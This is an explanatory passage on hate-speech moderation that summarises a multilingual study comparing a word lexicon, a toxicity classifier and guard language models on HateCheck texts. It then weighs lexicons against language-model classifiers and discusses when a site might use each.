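Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that moderation systems rely too much on words and too little on what a message does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older brother planning a surprise present could send this to a 13-year-old, and so could an adult stranger. Neither a word score nor a language model that receives only the message can distinguish the two cases.

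They tested five systems in 11 languages on texts from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless texts included condemnations of hate, swearing for emphasis and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The hateful texts contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The word list was HurtLex, which its makers translated semi-automatically from Italian into more than 50 languages. The table gives percentages for two of the languages.

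| System | Harmless English texts flagged | English hate missed | Harmless Arabic texts flagged | Arabic hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 | 8.6 | 28.7 | 63.4 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 | 0.7 | 69.0 | 15.9 |

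In English, the word list did worse than random guessing. The choice of texts made this almost certain to go poorly, because many of the harmless texts contained offensive words and none of the hateful ones did, so the test doesn't measure how well a list finds ordinary insults. But it shows that a longer list doesn't solve the problem of detecting hate without offensive words. When Sabadin and colleagues restored the very common words they had left out, the list missed 46% of the English hate instead of 61%, but flagged 70% of the harmless texts instead of 53%. Much of the hate the list caught contained identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false positives.

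The Hindi results show why one error rate isn't enough to judge a word list. The test texts were in Latin letters and the list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so the list flagged nothing. It therefore had no false positives but missed all the hate.

The larger language models were much better at distinguishing the two kinds of text in most languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. All three guard models were built to check requests to chatbots, so this was not quite their normal task. The general-purpose language models in Wang and Song's audit did much better on HateCheck, but that result covers the whole English test, including its many explicit insults.

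Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim, that a system built to recognise behaviour would do better across languages, remains untested. They also disclose that all three are connected to a company that sells such systems.

### Choosing between a lexicon and a language model

| | Lexicon | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One lookup per word, on any computer | One run of a large model per comment |
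| Transparency | Anyone can see which words led to a flag | A stated reason may not be the real cause of a decision |
| Context | None beyond the phrases on the list | The whole message, and the conversation if the developer supplies it |
| Stability | Scores stay the same until someone edits the list | Results can change when a provider updates the model |

Computing time matters most for very large collections of text. Lai-Lopez and colleagues needed about 40 minutes per language to rewrite up to 600 test sentences, or about four seconds per sentence, on one of the fastest processors available at the time. Classifying a comment is quicker than rewriting it, but a laptop can search millions of comments with a word list.

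A lexicon's advantage in transparency depends on how it was built. A score of 0.80 for "muslim" shows why a program flagged a comment but doesn't justify the flag. An induced lexicon should therefore include its word counts and the name of the dataset, so that people can check where a score came from.

Researchers who save a version of a lexicon can use it to repeat a measurement exactly ten years later. They can also keep a fixed copy of a language model if its developer lets them download it. But slang changes, so a fixed lexicon slowly finds less of the abuse that people write.

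The biggest difference is that a lexicon gives a slur the same score in a threat and in a court report, while current language models can often use context to distinguish the two. For a decision about a single comment, this usually outweighs the lexicon's advantages.

Lexicons suit jobs where a mistake does little harm or where the word itself is what matters. They work well for exploring a dataset, or for a children's game that bans certain words whatever the player means by them. A writing program can use one to underline a word and let the writer decide whether to change it.

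A site can also use a lexicon to cut the cost of running a language model, by sending the model only the comments the lexicon flags. If the site gets a million comments a day and the lexicon flags 5% of them, the model processes only 50,000. But hateful comments without listed words would never reach the model, so the site should also send it a random sample of unflagged comments. If the model finds much abuse in that sample, the lexicon is a poor first filter for that site.
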